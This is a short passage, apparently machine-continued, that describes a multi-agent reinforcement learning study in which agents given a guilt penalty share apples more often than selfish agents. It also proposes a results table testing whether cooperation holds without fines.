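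The new game should give selfish agents little reason to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues built a suitable game in which two agents are in separate rooms and all the apples start in one of them. The agent with the apples can press a button to send the ones it hasn't eaten to the other room, and the other agent can do nothing in return. Selfish agents didn't press the button, while agents with the guilt penalty pressed it significantly more often. In this test, the agents have to keep their reward formula and continue learning in the new game, since training in Cleanup doesn't involve the button.

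The main result would be a table showing the material outcome for every combination of weight and rule, and how much it varied between runs. The cells with a positive weight and no fine would test the optimist's claim that agents with better motives can cooperate without enforcement. The researchers could then replace one member of each group in those cells with a selfish agent, let the others keep learning, and see whether cooperation continues.
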